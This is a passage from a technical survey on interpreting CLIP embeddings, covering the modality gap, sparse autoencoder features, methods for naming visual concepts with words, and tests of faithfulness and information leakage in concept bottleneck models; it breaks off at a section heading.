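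They also gave their alignment loss a weight of only about 0.0001. In Lee and colleagues' simplified model, the Iso-Energy loss merges two directions only if its weight exceeds 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is 0.53 for baseball. The two papers scale their losses differently, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the loss would leave the baseball directions separate. This could explain why the loss barely changed the reconstruction error.

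A test of concept steering, which changes an embedding by adding a concept's direction to it, gives more direct evidence that the matched features are useful. For each of MSCOCO's 80 object categories, Lee and colleagues found the text feature most associated with captions that mention the object, then added the direction of its matched image feature to the embeddings of 100 photographs without the object. The images nearest the altered embeddings contained the object more consistently than with either loss-based method. This supports the matching but doesn't show how much of the difference between the image and text directions comes from the offset.

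### Can different directions contain a shared feature?

Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude from their aligned SAEs that features active in both modalities carry all the alignment between images and texts, while single-modality features account for the gap. Removing the single-modality features closed the gap without reducing performance. They therefore dispute Papadimitriou and colleagues' account, in which pairs of single-modality features connect images with texts.

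This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues too, but the same two vectors can fit both descriptions. Let m again be the unit vector halfway between the baseball directions, and let r be a perpendicular unit vector along their difference. Then

$$\phi = 0.89\,m + 0.46\,r, \qquad \psi = 0.89\,m - 0.46\,r$$

One dictionary could store φ for images and ψ for texts, which would make the concept look split. Another could reconstruct both vectors just as accurately by storing m as a shared feature, r as an image-only feature and −r as a text-only feature. Removing the two single-modality features would then leave the image and the text pointing in exactly the same direction. The results of Dhimoïla and colleagues therefore don't rule out a distance of 0.42 between the original directions.

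It matters more whether r is the same for every concept. If baseball, policemen and surfboards all differ between modalities along one direction, the apparent difference between their image and text features is largely the offset. The offset would then add a nearly constant amount to a text-defined concept vector's score for each image, with little effect on how the vector ranks images. If each concept has its own r, the vector for the word "baseball" also contains a component found in no baseball photograph, and other image content could activate it. Subtracting one mean vector can't remove this error, because it differs for each word. Comparing φ − ψ across many reliably matched concepts would help to distinguish the two cases.

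Dhimoïla and colleagues' findings suggest that both contribute. A few of their most active single-modality features act as constant biases, but these can't explain the mismatch that remains once the means are equal. Some of that mismatch is probably information that only one modality has, such as how a photograph is cropped, rather than a difference in the direction of a shared concept.

Their tests on artificial data also show that a split dictionary is poor evidence that the directions differ. They generated embeddings from known features, with cosines similar to CLIP's. When the shared concepts had identical directions in both modalities, an ordinary SAE recovered their activation pattern with an accuracy of 0.29, compared with 0.52 for the aligned SAE. When the directions differed, both SAEs scored about 0.82. The ordinary SAE's lower score therefore came when the directions were identical,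 so a difference in direction can't explain it.

Lee and colleagues got a different result on their own artificial data, where a shared SAE had lower errors than separate ones when the directions were identical. The experiments may not conflict, because Lee and colleagues measured how accurately the SAEs reconstructed embeddings and feature directions rather than how well they recovered the pattern of activations. However, whether an SAE finds shared concepts evidently depends on more than the angle between their directions.

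### Building shared features into the model

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, tried to improve the features shared between images and text by changing only how the SAE treats images. They trained one SAE on image patches and text tokens from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that generates text from images and text. Their method divides each image into regions using the model's attention and the distance between patches. It then encourages each feature to be concentrated in one region, and encourages patches in the same region to share features.

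At one layer, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The regions come from the same grouping method that Liao and colleagues used in training, so this is not an independent test. They also asked a language model whether each feature's image and text examples expressed the same concept, and the share of consistent features rose by a modest 4.3% at another layer. The internal tokens of a generative model may behave differently from CLIP's final embeddings.

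In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) instead changed CLIP itself. They widened its output 72-fold, to 55,296 entries, and applied ReLU to keep every entry non-negative. They trained the model from scratch with the usual contrastive loss on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. Fewer than 1% of entries are active for a typical image, so each can serve as a feature without a separate SAE.

This design discourages the model from using separate entries for the same concept in images and texts. When all entries are at least zero, an image and a caption can have a positive dot product only if some entry is active in both. If every concept used one entry for images and another for texts, all matched pairs would have a cosine of zero, and the model could not distinguish them from mismatched pairs. An ordinary CLIP has no such constraint because its cosines don't depend on the choice of axes.

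Most of Sparse CLIP's features respond to both images and texts, as measured by the modality score that Papadimitriou and colleagues used. This was already true after 1% of training, so the features did not begin as separate image and text features that merged later. Their meanings could still change during training. One feature first responded to red fruits and assorted animals, then to rose hips, and finally to dog roses.

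Sparse CLIP kept most of the ordinary model's performance. It averaged 75.6% accuracy on six general classification tests, against 75.1% for an ordinary model trained for comparison, but it was 0.9 points worse on ImageNet. On MSCOCO, image-to-text recall fell from 62.7% to 59.9%, and text-to-image recall fell from 45.5% to 43.7%. Qin and colleagues suspect that recall fell because the sparse model concentrates on the main subject of a photograph, while MSCOCO captions often mention several subjects.

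Adding an SAE to an existing model seems to lower recall much more. In Qin and colleagues' tests, a large version of OpenAI's CLIP had an image-to-text recall of 56.4%. Lee and colleagues' matched SAE features for a model of the same size reached 22.6%, although the test procedures may have differed.

Sparse CLIP shows that a model can use the same features for images and texts with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's CLIP does this. Qin and colleagues caution that insights from their models don't transfer directly to existing ones. Someone explaining a classifier built on ordinary CLIP has to work with the directions that ordinary CLIP learned.

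## How are visual concepts named with text, and what does the gap do to the names?

A concept vector learned from photographs is a list of several hundred numbers, so most readers of an explanation rely on the concept's name. Researchers find names by comparing the vector with word embeddings, rebuilding it as a sum of several word embeddings, or looking at the images that activate the concept. The modality gap affects these procedures differently because they compare different scores.

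### The nearest word

Rao and colleagues choose names for their SAE's features from the 20,000 most frequent English words. They embed every word with CLIP's text encoder and give each feature the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the feature's decoder vector. (Their printed formula selects the lowest, evidently a misprint.) They reason that the decoder vector is what the SAE would output for an image containing only that concept, and that CLIP's training gives an image a high cosine similarity with its caption.

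Prasse and colleagues apply the same rule to cluster centroids. Each of their concepts is the average embedding of a cluster of image regions, and its name is the common English word whose embedding is nearest.

Both procedures rank many words for one vector. In the four-part expansion of a similarity score, the parts that can affect such a ranking are the match between word and concept and the text term, a bias that favours some words whatever the concept is. Suppose that a cluster of dog photographs has the following scores (the numbers are invented):

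| | Content match | Bias | Score | Score after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| "photo" | 0.06 | +0.05 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The generic word scores higher, 0.11 to 0.08. Centring both the concept vector and the words removes the bias, and "dog" then scores higher, 0.10 to 0.06.

Only the subtraction on the image side changes the order of the words, unless the program then rescales the centred word vectors to length one. Rescaling favours words close to the average text, because their centred vectors are short.

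The gap causes only part of the bias, and the rest is the bonus for words near the average text. Suppose this bonus makes up 0.04 of the bias of "photo" and −0.01 of the bias of "dog". Closing the gap by shifting the images until their mean equalled the text mean would then still leave "photo" ahead of "dog", by 0.10 to 0.09, whereas centring would correct the name.

A concept vector picks up the bias in proportion to how much of the mean image embedding $\mu_x$ it contains. Write the vector as $c = a\,\mu_x + r$, with r perpendicular to $\mu_x$. Its dot product with a centred word embedding $\tilde{y}$ is then

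$$c\cdot\tilde{y} = a\,(\mu_x\cdot\tilde{y}) + r\cdot\tilde{y}$$

For the centroid of a cluster, a is about 1, because averaging cancels the differences between images and keeps their shared mean. For an SAE feature, a can be close to zero if a bias term or a few other features represent the mean. The names Prasse and colleagues give to clusters should therefore be generic words more often than the names Rao and colleagues give to SAE features, even though the naming rule is the same. Checking this would take one dot product per concept.

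Rao and colleagues found that names were more accurate when the cosine between the word and the feature was higher. This is mild evidence that the bias doesn't determine most names for SAE features, because if it did, many of the highest cosines would belong to words like "photo" and would be a poor guide to accuracy. The names they display, such as "turquoise", "fog" and "asleep", are specific, but they chose these examples from features with high cosines.

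Prasse and colleagues delete unwanted concepts by comparing each concept's cosine with a fixed threshold, so the length of the gap vector affects which concepts they delete. A threshold that works for one version of CLIP may delete too few or too many concepts in another.

### Sums of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, describe an image with a weighted list of words instead of one word. For a centred image embedding z and a matrix C whose columns are centred word embeddings, SpLiCE solves

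$$\min_{w\,\ge\,0}\ \lVert Cw-z\rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises the difference between the image and the weighted sum of words. The second term pushes most of the weights w to zero, and a λ of around 0.2 to 0.3 typically leaves 5 to 20 words. The weights can't be negative, because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. The same calculation can name a concept vector if that vector replaces z.

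The vocabulary contains the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a public set of image-text pairs. Bhalla and colleagues first removed unsafe captions and dropped any term whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another term's.

The method assumes that CLIP's embedding of several concepts together is roughly a weighted sum of their separate embeddings. To check this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two images in opposite corners of a blank frame and approximated the embedding of the combined image with a weighted sum of the two images' embeddings. The best weights were close to one half each, and on ImageNet the weighted sum had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 with the true embedding. For two captions joined together, the cosine similarity was 0.88.

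Centring is essential to this procedure because images and words otherwise occupy two separate cones, and a sum of word vectors with positive weights can't leave the cone of the words. Bhalla and colleagues subtract the mean of MSCOCO's images from each image and the mean of the vocabulary from each word, then rescale every vector to length one. Average cosines within and between modalities fall to about zero. Subtracting the means makes this almost automatic, so it doesn't show that each word now points the same way as the images it describes.

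Bhalla and colleagues also decomposed the mean image embedding into words. With a centred vocabulary, the result was "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", so real CLIP embeddings contain something like the invented bias towards "photo". They conclude that centring removes information about the modality and little else. Whether this holds depends on which images are used to compute the mean. The mean of a bird dataset would contain "bird", and subtracting it would weaken that word in every name. The risk is lower with MSCOCO, which shows varied everyday scenes.

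With centring, SpLiCE still uses photographic terms where they fit. It returned "macro shot" for a close-up and "blackandwhite bw" for a black-and-white picture.

A short list of words loses some of the embedding. With 20 to 35 words per image, zero-shot accuracy changed as follows:

| Dataset | Original CLIP embedding | Rebuilt from words |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67% | 66% |
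| STL10 (objects) | 96% | 96% |
| VOC 2007 (objects) | 92% | 83% |

With 512 words, ImageNet accuracy matched the original 55.2%, but no one could use a 512-word list as an explanation.

The cosine between the original and rebuilt embeddings was often no higher than with a dictionary of 15,000 random vectors, although the words gave far better classification. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the part lost in rebuilding is non-semantic noise. That is possible, but zero-shot accuracy tests only the content that separates the class names, so the lost part could also include visual details that no short phrase describes, or shared concepts whose image and text directions differ.

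### Directions from data and from weights

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Varimax method, which learns concepts from image embeddings and names them afterwards. It applies SVD to a matrix of image embeddings to get perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the data they account for. These directions often mix several themes, so the method rotates them until each image has large scores on a few directions and scores near zero on the rest.

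Varimax rotates the directions to make the squared scores as variable as possible. For example, if two images score (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) on two directions, every squared score is 0.5. Varimax would turn the directions by 45 degrees, which gives each image its own concept, with a squared score of 1 on one direction and 0 on the other.

To name a concept, Zhao and colleagues compute its dot product with the embeddings of many text descriptions and keep the highest-scoring ones. ChatGPT wrote these descriptions for the ImageNet classes. For a concept of butterflies feeding on flowers, the top descriptions included "Close-up of butterfly feeding on a flower". Without the rotation, the top descriptions for the corresponding direction mentioned a rain barrel, a room divider and the Gulf of Mexico as well as a butterfly.

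The naming procedure has no explicit centring step. It may not need one, because the first SVD direction largely captures the mean, and the other directions are perpendicular to the first. A concept made only from those other directions would have a value of a close to zero, and therefore little bias towards generic words. Zhao and colleagues leave out the first direction when they test for statistical structure, but their naming algorithm keeps it, and the rotation can spread the mean over several concepts.

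Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, look for directions in CLIP's weights instead. Their method, SITH, examines attention heads, the components that move information between parts of an image. A matrix W determines what each head writes, and SVD splits it into separate channels:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The head reads along $u_i$ and writes along $v_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. The last four layers of the model studied have 4,096 such channels. For each channel, SITH maps $v_i$ into CLIP's shared space, centres it as SpLiCE does, and describes it with about five phrases from a set of 1.35 million taken from ConceptNet.

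Gentile and colleagues point out that if the vocabulary contains only "apple" and "red", the nearest-word rule will reduce "a red apple" to one or the other. Listing the closest few words doesn't reliably help, because they may be near-synonyms. A greedy algorithm called matching pursuit instead picks the closest word, subtracts its contribution and compares the remaining words with what is left. Suppose that "apple" has a cosine of 0.8 with "fruit" and 0.1 with "red" (again with invented numbers):

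| | Dot product with the concept | Dot product after subtracting "apple" |
|---|---|---|
| "apple" | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| "fruit" | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| "red" | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The two closest words are "apple" and "fruit", but matching pursuit returns "apple" and "red".

SITH's version, called COMP, adds a bonus for words that resemble those already chosen:

$$\text{score}(y) = r\cdot y + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} y\cdot s$$

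Here r is the unexplained remainder and S is the set of chosen words. With λ at 0.3, "red" still scores higher than "fruit", at 0.55 to 0.30. If the concept contained less red, so that the 0.52 were only 0.20, "fruit" would score higher, at 0.30 to 0.23. The bonus can therefore replace a weaker second meaning with a near-synonym and make a mixed direction look purer than it is.

A list of phrases can also convey a concept that no single phrase names. For one direction, SITH returned "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". A reader can infer from the list that the direction represents pairs, but "two girls" alone would be misleading.

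SITH's use of centring is harder to justify than SpLiCE's. A singular vector is not an image embedding, and its sign is arbitrary, so it may not contain the mean image embedding exactly once. The mapping into the shared space adds a learned constant, which may supply part of the mean. But if the vector contains none of it, subtracting the mean creates the opposite bias. With the biases from the dog example, a direction whose true matches were 0.10 for "photo" and 0.06 for "dog" would end up with 0.05 for "photo" and 0.08 for "dog". Removing only the vector's component along the mean would avoid this.

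Gentile and colleagues call SITH fully data-free, but its centring step uses a mean computed from the images of Conceptual Captions 12M. Their ablations compare vocabularies and decomposition algorithms, so they don't show whether centring improves the names.

### Names from the images that activate a concept

CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng introduced in 2022, names a neuron from its behaviour over a set of images. It records how strongly each image activates the neuron and how similar CLIP finds each image to each word, then picks the word whose pattern of similarities best matches the pattern of activations. A simplified version with correlations shows the difference from nearest-word naming (the numbers are invented):

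| | Dog photo 1 | Dog photo 2 | Boat | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neuron's activation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| similarity to "dog" | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| similarity to "photo" | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

"Photo" is closer than "dog" to every image, but its correlation with the activations is 0, while the correlation for "dog" is 0.99. Adding a constant to a word's scores doesn't change its correlation, so the text term has no effect. The procedure still depends on CLIP's ability to recognise dogs, and it can confuse things that always appear together in the chosen images.

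In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) name concepts without comparing vectors with words. Their method, PCBM-ReD, trains an SAE on image embeddings and collects the images that activate each feature most. A multimodal language model (Llama-3.2-11B-Vision) describes those images, and a text model (DeepSeek-V3) summarises the descriptions into candidate names. The gap in CLIP can't affect these names, because the models that write them don't use CLIP's embeddings.

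The gap can still affect the final classifier, because PCBM-ReD scores a new image by decomposing its embedding into the text embeddings of the concept names. It uses the SAE features to find the concepts, but not to score them. Under the definitions used here, the concepts are text-defined even though their names came from images.

The text model also filters the names, favouring concepts that are visible, distinguish the classes and are not shortcuts such as background features. This makes the explanations more sensible, but a classifier may rely on the background, and the filter would then hide a feature that the user needs to know about.

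Language models can also write names that are too vague. In examples from Gong and colleagues, "mix of brown, black, gray colors" was the top concept for both basal cell carcinoma and melanocytic nevi, which are ordinary moles. They acknowledge that general-purpose models may lack the terminology for medical images.

### Which naming errors come from the gap?

A wrong name can have several causes, and they call for different remedies:

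| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| the bias favours a generic word | "photo" for a cluster of dogs (invented) | remove the mean from the concept vector |
| the vocabulary lacks the right term | "apple" for a red apple | add terms or combine several |
| the concept mixes several things | one SVD direction for furniture and animals | find a better concept vector |
| the word is only associated with the image | "doll" for people in kimonos | test the concept on images of each thing separately |

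The gap contributes to the first of these errors. It arguably also contributes when the image and text directions for a concept differ, since a neighbouring word may then score higher than the right one even after centring.

In SpLiCE, "doll" was the seventh most common concept for ImageNet's kimono class, although every image showed a real person. SpLiCE had already centred the embeddings, so the offset between the means can't explain the error. Bhalla and colleagues attribute it to a bias in CLIP or in its training captions.

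A concept name can be surprising but correct. SpLiCE linked monarch butterflies with "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the butterfly images in ImageNet's validation set do contain purple flowers. For face powder it returned "benefit", the name of a cosmetics brand visible in the images. These names would mislead only a reader who thought they described the butterfly or the powder itself.

Vocabularies often lack the words needed to describe specialised images. Many ImageNet classes are animals such as the red-breasted merganser, which one or two everyday words can't identify. Adding the class names to SpLiCE's vocabulary substantially improved its accuracy. The cause is less clear in a case reported by Zhao and colleagues, where a concept for screws was matched to "two drumsticks", "bassoon reeds" and a pencil factory, along with a screwdriver set. The list of descriptions may have lacked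 a good phrase for screws, or the direction may represent thin, elongated objects in general. Adding "a pile of screws" to the list would help to show which explanation is right.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a fixed vocabulary causes unavoidable reconstruction error if no linear combination of its words can produce the true concept vectors. This condition probably doesn't hold for SpLiCE, because its 15,000 terms very likely span all 512 dimensions of the embedding. If they do, every vector is an exact linear combination of them. In practice, reconstruction is limited because a readable name can use only a few words, with positive weights.

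Larger vocabularies reconstruct SITH's directions better, and ConceptNet did so better than three smaller collections at every list length Gentile and colleagues tried. They note that SpLiCE's pruning can remove distinctions such as the one between "cherry red" and "scarlet red". However, having more candidates also makes it easier to find a close numerical match, whether or not it fits the meaning. Bhalla and colleagues' experiments with random dictionaries already showed that much less meaningful vectors can give a similar cosine.

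Absence is especially hard to name. The average cosine similarity between a word and the same word preceded by "not" was 0.87 before centring and 0.61 after. Centring separated antonyms much more, lowering their similarity from 0.72 to 0.14. A feature that responds to the absence of something may therefore be named after the missing thing.

### Do the names fit?

Most tests of concept names ask people or language models to rate them. Rao and colleagues sampled SAE features with high, intermediate and low cosine similarity to their names. They showed people the most activating images from three datasets and asked whether the images shared a concept and whether the name described it. People found the SAE features significantly more consistent than CLIP's own neurons, which Rao and colleagues named with CLIP-Dissect. Since both the concepts and the naming method differed, the comparison can't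 show which method gives better names.

Bhalla and colleagues asked users to rate explanations for 20 correctly classified ImageNet images from 1 to 5. SpLiCE's explanations scored significantly higher than those of two concept bottleneck methods for relevance to the image and informativeness. In Gong and colleagues' study, 39 volunteers rated whether concepts were visible, described the image and had a causal link to the class. PCBM-ReD's concepts scored higher than those a language model had written from the class names alone. Both studies compare whole systems with different vocabularies and ways of choosing concepts, so they provide little evidence about the gap.

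Gentile and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate whether the phrases for each direction formed a coherent set, which is the quality that COMP's bonus promotes. A high rating doesn't mean that the phrases fit the direction. They also had a vision-language model compare the phrases with the images closest to the direction, and its ratings were consistently high across the last four layers. This is better evidence, but a vague name can also pass. For example, "animal" fits every top image of a dog concept. Having the judge use the name to pick out the activating images from a mixed set would penalise vagueness.

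Another way to test the names is to delete concepts by name and measure how much accuracy falls. When Bhalla and colleagues deleted "glasses" and "eyewear" from SpLiCE's descriptions of faces, zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%. The names referred to the right content, but some information about glasses seems to have remained under other words.

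Three of the methods have also been through this test on Waterbirds, a dataset that puts some birds on the wrong background, such as waterbirds on land. If the names are right, deleting the background concepts should help the classifier with the birds it finds hardest:

| Method | What the researchers deleted | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpLiCE | "bamboo", "forest" and related terms | 48% | 60% |
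| Varimax | concepts matched to descriptions of backgrounds | 38.1% | 60.7% |
| SITH | directions with background-related names | 47.9% | 70.6% |

The three experiments used different models and classifiers, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable. For SITH, deleting the same number of random directions reduced accuracy to 45.1%, so deletion alone probably didn't cause the gain. The names were good enough to identify background features as a group. But the test doesn't show whether each name is exact, because "rainforest" and "bamboo" lead to the same deletion.

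SITH was much less successful with unsafe content. Gentile and colleagues suppressed directions whose names suggested violence, nudity and similar themes, then measured how often unsafe queries retrieved the safe match in the top ten results. The rate rose only from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%. Many of the relevant directions may have had names that didn't suggest unsafe content, or the information may lie outside the attention heads that SITH edited.

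The most direct evidence that centring improves names comes from an ablation of SpLiCE. Bhalla and colleagues used text-embedding distances to compare the words SpLiCE assigned to MSCOCO images with the words in human captions. Without centring, the assigned words matched the captions less well, and classification accuracy and reconstruction also got worse.

This result may not carry over to nearest-word naming. SpLiCE needs centring so that positive sums of words can approximate images, whereas the nearest-word rule works on any vector and is affected only by the bias. The benefit of centring for an SAE feature should depend on how much of the image mean the feature contains, which could be very little for many features. One could test this by naming the same features and cluster centroids with and without the mean, then asking people who don't know which name is which to choose the better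 one for each set of images.

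## What makes a concept explanation faithful, and how can that be tested?

A concept with a fitting name can still mislead a reader if the classifier doesn't rely on it. Most tests of an explanation check either whether its concepts match the image or whether the classifier uses them, but not both.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

Researchers use the word "faithful" in two senses. Concept faithfulness is the degree to which a concept's score tracks the presence of the property the concept stands for. Model faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model uses to reach its output. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) uses the first sense, calling a concept layer faithful if its scores match the true concepts as closely as possible on the task's images. *FACE* (2025), which introduces a method for extracting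 concepts from a classifier, uses the second, counting an explanation as faithful if it highlights the concepts that the model uses.

An explanation that uses a random vector can have model faithfulness without concept faithfulness. Suppose someone names the vector "crest", and the final linear layer multiplies its score by 2 and adds the result to the total for the class "cardinal". An explanation that lists this contribution describes the calculation exactly, but the score has nothing to do with crests. *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (Byrman et al., 2025) reports a milder case. When Byrman et al. reproduced the classifier that Rao and colleagues built on named SAE features, many of the active features didn't seem to match their names.

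Conversely, a classifier may contain an accurate crest detector but identify the species from the background. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a similar case in ECBM, one of the four architectures it compares. ECBM predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts, so even perfect concept scores wouldn't show how it reached its answer.

### Which model does the explanation describe?

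Researchers sometimes build a concept bottleneck on CLIP to learn how CLIP itself classifies images. Sammani and Deligiannis (2024), in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, object that the bottleneck explains a different classifier. Let the rows of T be the embeddings of the class names, let the rows of C be the embeddings of the concepts, and let W and b be the weights and intercepts of the trained final layer. For an image embedding x, the two sets of class scores are

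$$\text{zero-shot: } Tx, \qquad \text{bottleneck: } WCx + b$$

The bottleneck's explanation applies to CLIP's own rule only if both formulas rank the classes the same way. Training fits W to the class labels, so the rankings need not agree. On ImageNet, one version of CLIP reached 67.7% accuracy with its zero-shot rule and 71.95% with Label-free CBM, a bottleneck built from CLIP's image-text similarities. If both figures come from the same images, the two classifiers must disagree on at least 4.25% of them.

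Sammani and Deligiannis also cite an experiment by Yun, Bhalla and colleagues (2022), who trained one linear classifier on true concept labels and another on CLIP's similarities. When both were tested on the true labels, the first reached about 97% accuracy, while the second came close to 0% in some cases. This suggests that the second classifier had learned to use the similarities for something other than the named concepts. However, CLIP's similarities occupy a narrow range, so weights fitted to them may fail on labels of zero and one simply because the scale differs. Sammani and Deligiannis add that the experiment used specialised datasets such as CUB, where CLIP performs poorly, so the result may not apply to ImageNet.

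Their objection matters to someone who wants to understand CLIP, but much less to a hospital that deploys the bottleneck model, because the bottleneck is then the model that needs explaining. Avoiding training is also not enough to make an explanation faithful. Sammani and Deligiannis explain a zero-shot prediction partly with phrases whose embeddings lie near that of the class name, but CLIP compares the image only with the class name, so whether those phrases describe what CLIP used still has to be tested.

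### What do the tests measure?

The common tests measure different things, and a poor explanation can pass each of them:

| Test | What it measures | How a poor explanation can pass |
|---|---|---|
| concept accuracy | agreement between concept scores and labels | the concept is rare and the detector always answers "absent" |
| localisation | whether the score depends on the right part of the image | a detector for "black wings" responds to wings of any colour |
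| deletion or intervention | whether changing a concept changes the output | the model uses the score, but the score has the wrong name |
| reconstruction | how much of the embedding the concepts preserve | meaningless directions preserve it equally well |
| prediction by people | whether the explanation helps people predict the model's output | people guess the output from the photograph |

Concept accuracy and localisation both test whether a concept explanation is faithful. If 5% of photographs show a crest, a detector that always predicts "absent" is 95% accurate, so the share of crests a detector finds is more informative than its accuracy. Accuracy also depends on the labels, and CUB's majority-vote labels can be wrong for an individual photograph.

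A localisation test checks whether the evidence for a concept lies where the concept is, for example by comparing a heatmap with a marked region. Prasse and colleagues use such a test for their region-based concepts. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) alters parts of the image instead. Its faithfulness score is the correlation between how strongly an alteration affects a concept's region and how much the concept's score changes. For example, the "crest" score should change when the crest is blurred but not when the sky is. This shows which part of the image the concept's score comes from, but not whether the classifier uses that score.

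Deletion tests measure model faithfulness. *FACE* removes the most important concepts from the model's internal representation step by step and records how far accuracy falls, then adds them to a blank representation and records how quickly accuracy recovers. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* compares removing the top concepts with removing random ones, which is a useful control because removing almost anything can hurt performance somewhat.

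What an intervention tests depends on where the researcher makes it. Setting the "crest" score to zero inside a bottleneck tests only the final layer, and a random concept would pass. Removing the crest from the photograph also tests the concept layer, but covering it with a grey rectangle makes the picture unlike anything in the training data, so the output might change because the picture is strange. Sammani and Deligiannis reduce this problem by blurring regions instead of blanking them out.

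Deletion tests can also contradict one another. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) study three criteria for explanations that select or weight parts of an input. Sufficiency is the drop in the output when only the chosen parts remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those parts are removed, so higher is better. Infidelity is the average squared error when the explanation's weights are used to predict how the output will change. The paper proves that any two of these criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

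The same thing can happen with concepts. Suppose a model gives "cardinal" a probability of 0.95, and its crest and black face mask are interchangeable evidence, while the orange beak adds something that neither provides (the numbers are invented):

| Concept in the explanation | Probability with only this concept | Probability without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crest | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
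| orange beak | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The crest does better on sufficiency and the beak does better on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because sufficiency measures whether a concept is enough for the answer and comprehensiveness measures whether it is necessary. Sammani and Deligiannis found a similar split in practice. Their explanations did better than a trained bottleneck on deletion (2.42 against 3.15, where lower is better) but worse on insertion (3.12 against 3.39, where higher is better).

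Infidelity is not a useful test of faithfulness in a bottleneck with a linear final layer. The listed contributions predict every change in the class total exactly, so infidelity with respect to the concept scores is zero, even for random concepts.

Reconstruction tests how much the concepts leave out. If an embedding is a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a remainder r, its dot product with the embedding t of a class name is

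$$t\cdot x = \sum_i w_i\,(t\cdot c_i) + t\cdot r$$

This decomposition, which SpLiCE makes possible, keeps CLIP's zero-shot rule, so it avoids the objection that the explanation describes a new classifier. But the remainder, which the concepts don't explain, can still determine the prediction. If the correct class leads by 0.02 and the concepts account for only 0.005 of that, the explanation covers a quarter of the lead, however plausible its words are.

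To test explanations with people, researchers could show them some of the model's answers with explanations, then ask them to predict its answers on new images. A control group would see the same answers without explanations. The best test images are ones the model gets wrong, because people can't predict those answers just by recognising what the image shows. In most user studies, participants answer easier questions. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a model whose concept contributions can be traced exactly to its output, and users found its concepts more interpretable than those of earlier methods. Those ratings don't show that users could predict the model's answers.

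### Information leakage

A concept score can be accurate and still carry information that the concept's name doesn't suggest. Suppose a model gives every cardinal a "crest" score of 0.9 and every blue jay 0.8. Both species have crests, so both scores are correct, but the final layer can distinguish the two species by this score alone. Researchers call this information leakage. An explanation that cites the crest is misleading, because the presence of a crest doesn't separate cardinals from blue jays.

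*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures this with concept-task leakage. For a true concept label c, a predicted score ĉ and a class y,

$$\mathrm{CTL} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c;y)-I(c;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the class. With equal numbers of cardinals and blue jays, the true crest label gives no information about the species, but the score determines it completely, so the leakage is 1. A related measure, inter-concept leakage, applies the same comparison to pairs of concepts.

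How a bottleneck is trained affects whether it can exploit leaked information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) distinguishes three training procedures. In independent training, the final layer learns from true concept labels, so it cannot learn to use the difference between a score of 0.9 and one of 0.8. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of a finished concept layer, and in joint training, both layers learn together. Sequential and joint training let the final layer exploit any information in the scores, and joint training also lets the concept layer put more class information into the scores.

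Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove the leak in the crest example. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this approach, called a hard bottleneck. But many rounded scores together can still identify a class, and rounding can lower accuracy when the concept list is too short for the task. Some designs instead let the final layer also use image information that bypasses the concept scores. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting such models to their concepts can substantially reduce accuracy. The listed concepts are then only part of the reason for the answer.

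Low leakage doesn't guarantee faithfulness. In *Measuring What Matters*, ECBM had a concept-task leakage of only 0.002, compared with 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, because ECBM bypassed its concepts altogether.

Another test deletes the concepts that contribute most. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) predicts that a model with little leakage will lose accuracy quickly, because the remaining concepts carry little leaked information that could make up for the deleted ones. But a model that uses only five concepts per class will also lose accuracy quickly, regardless of what information those five scores contain.

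### Why can random concepts be accurate?

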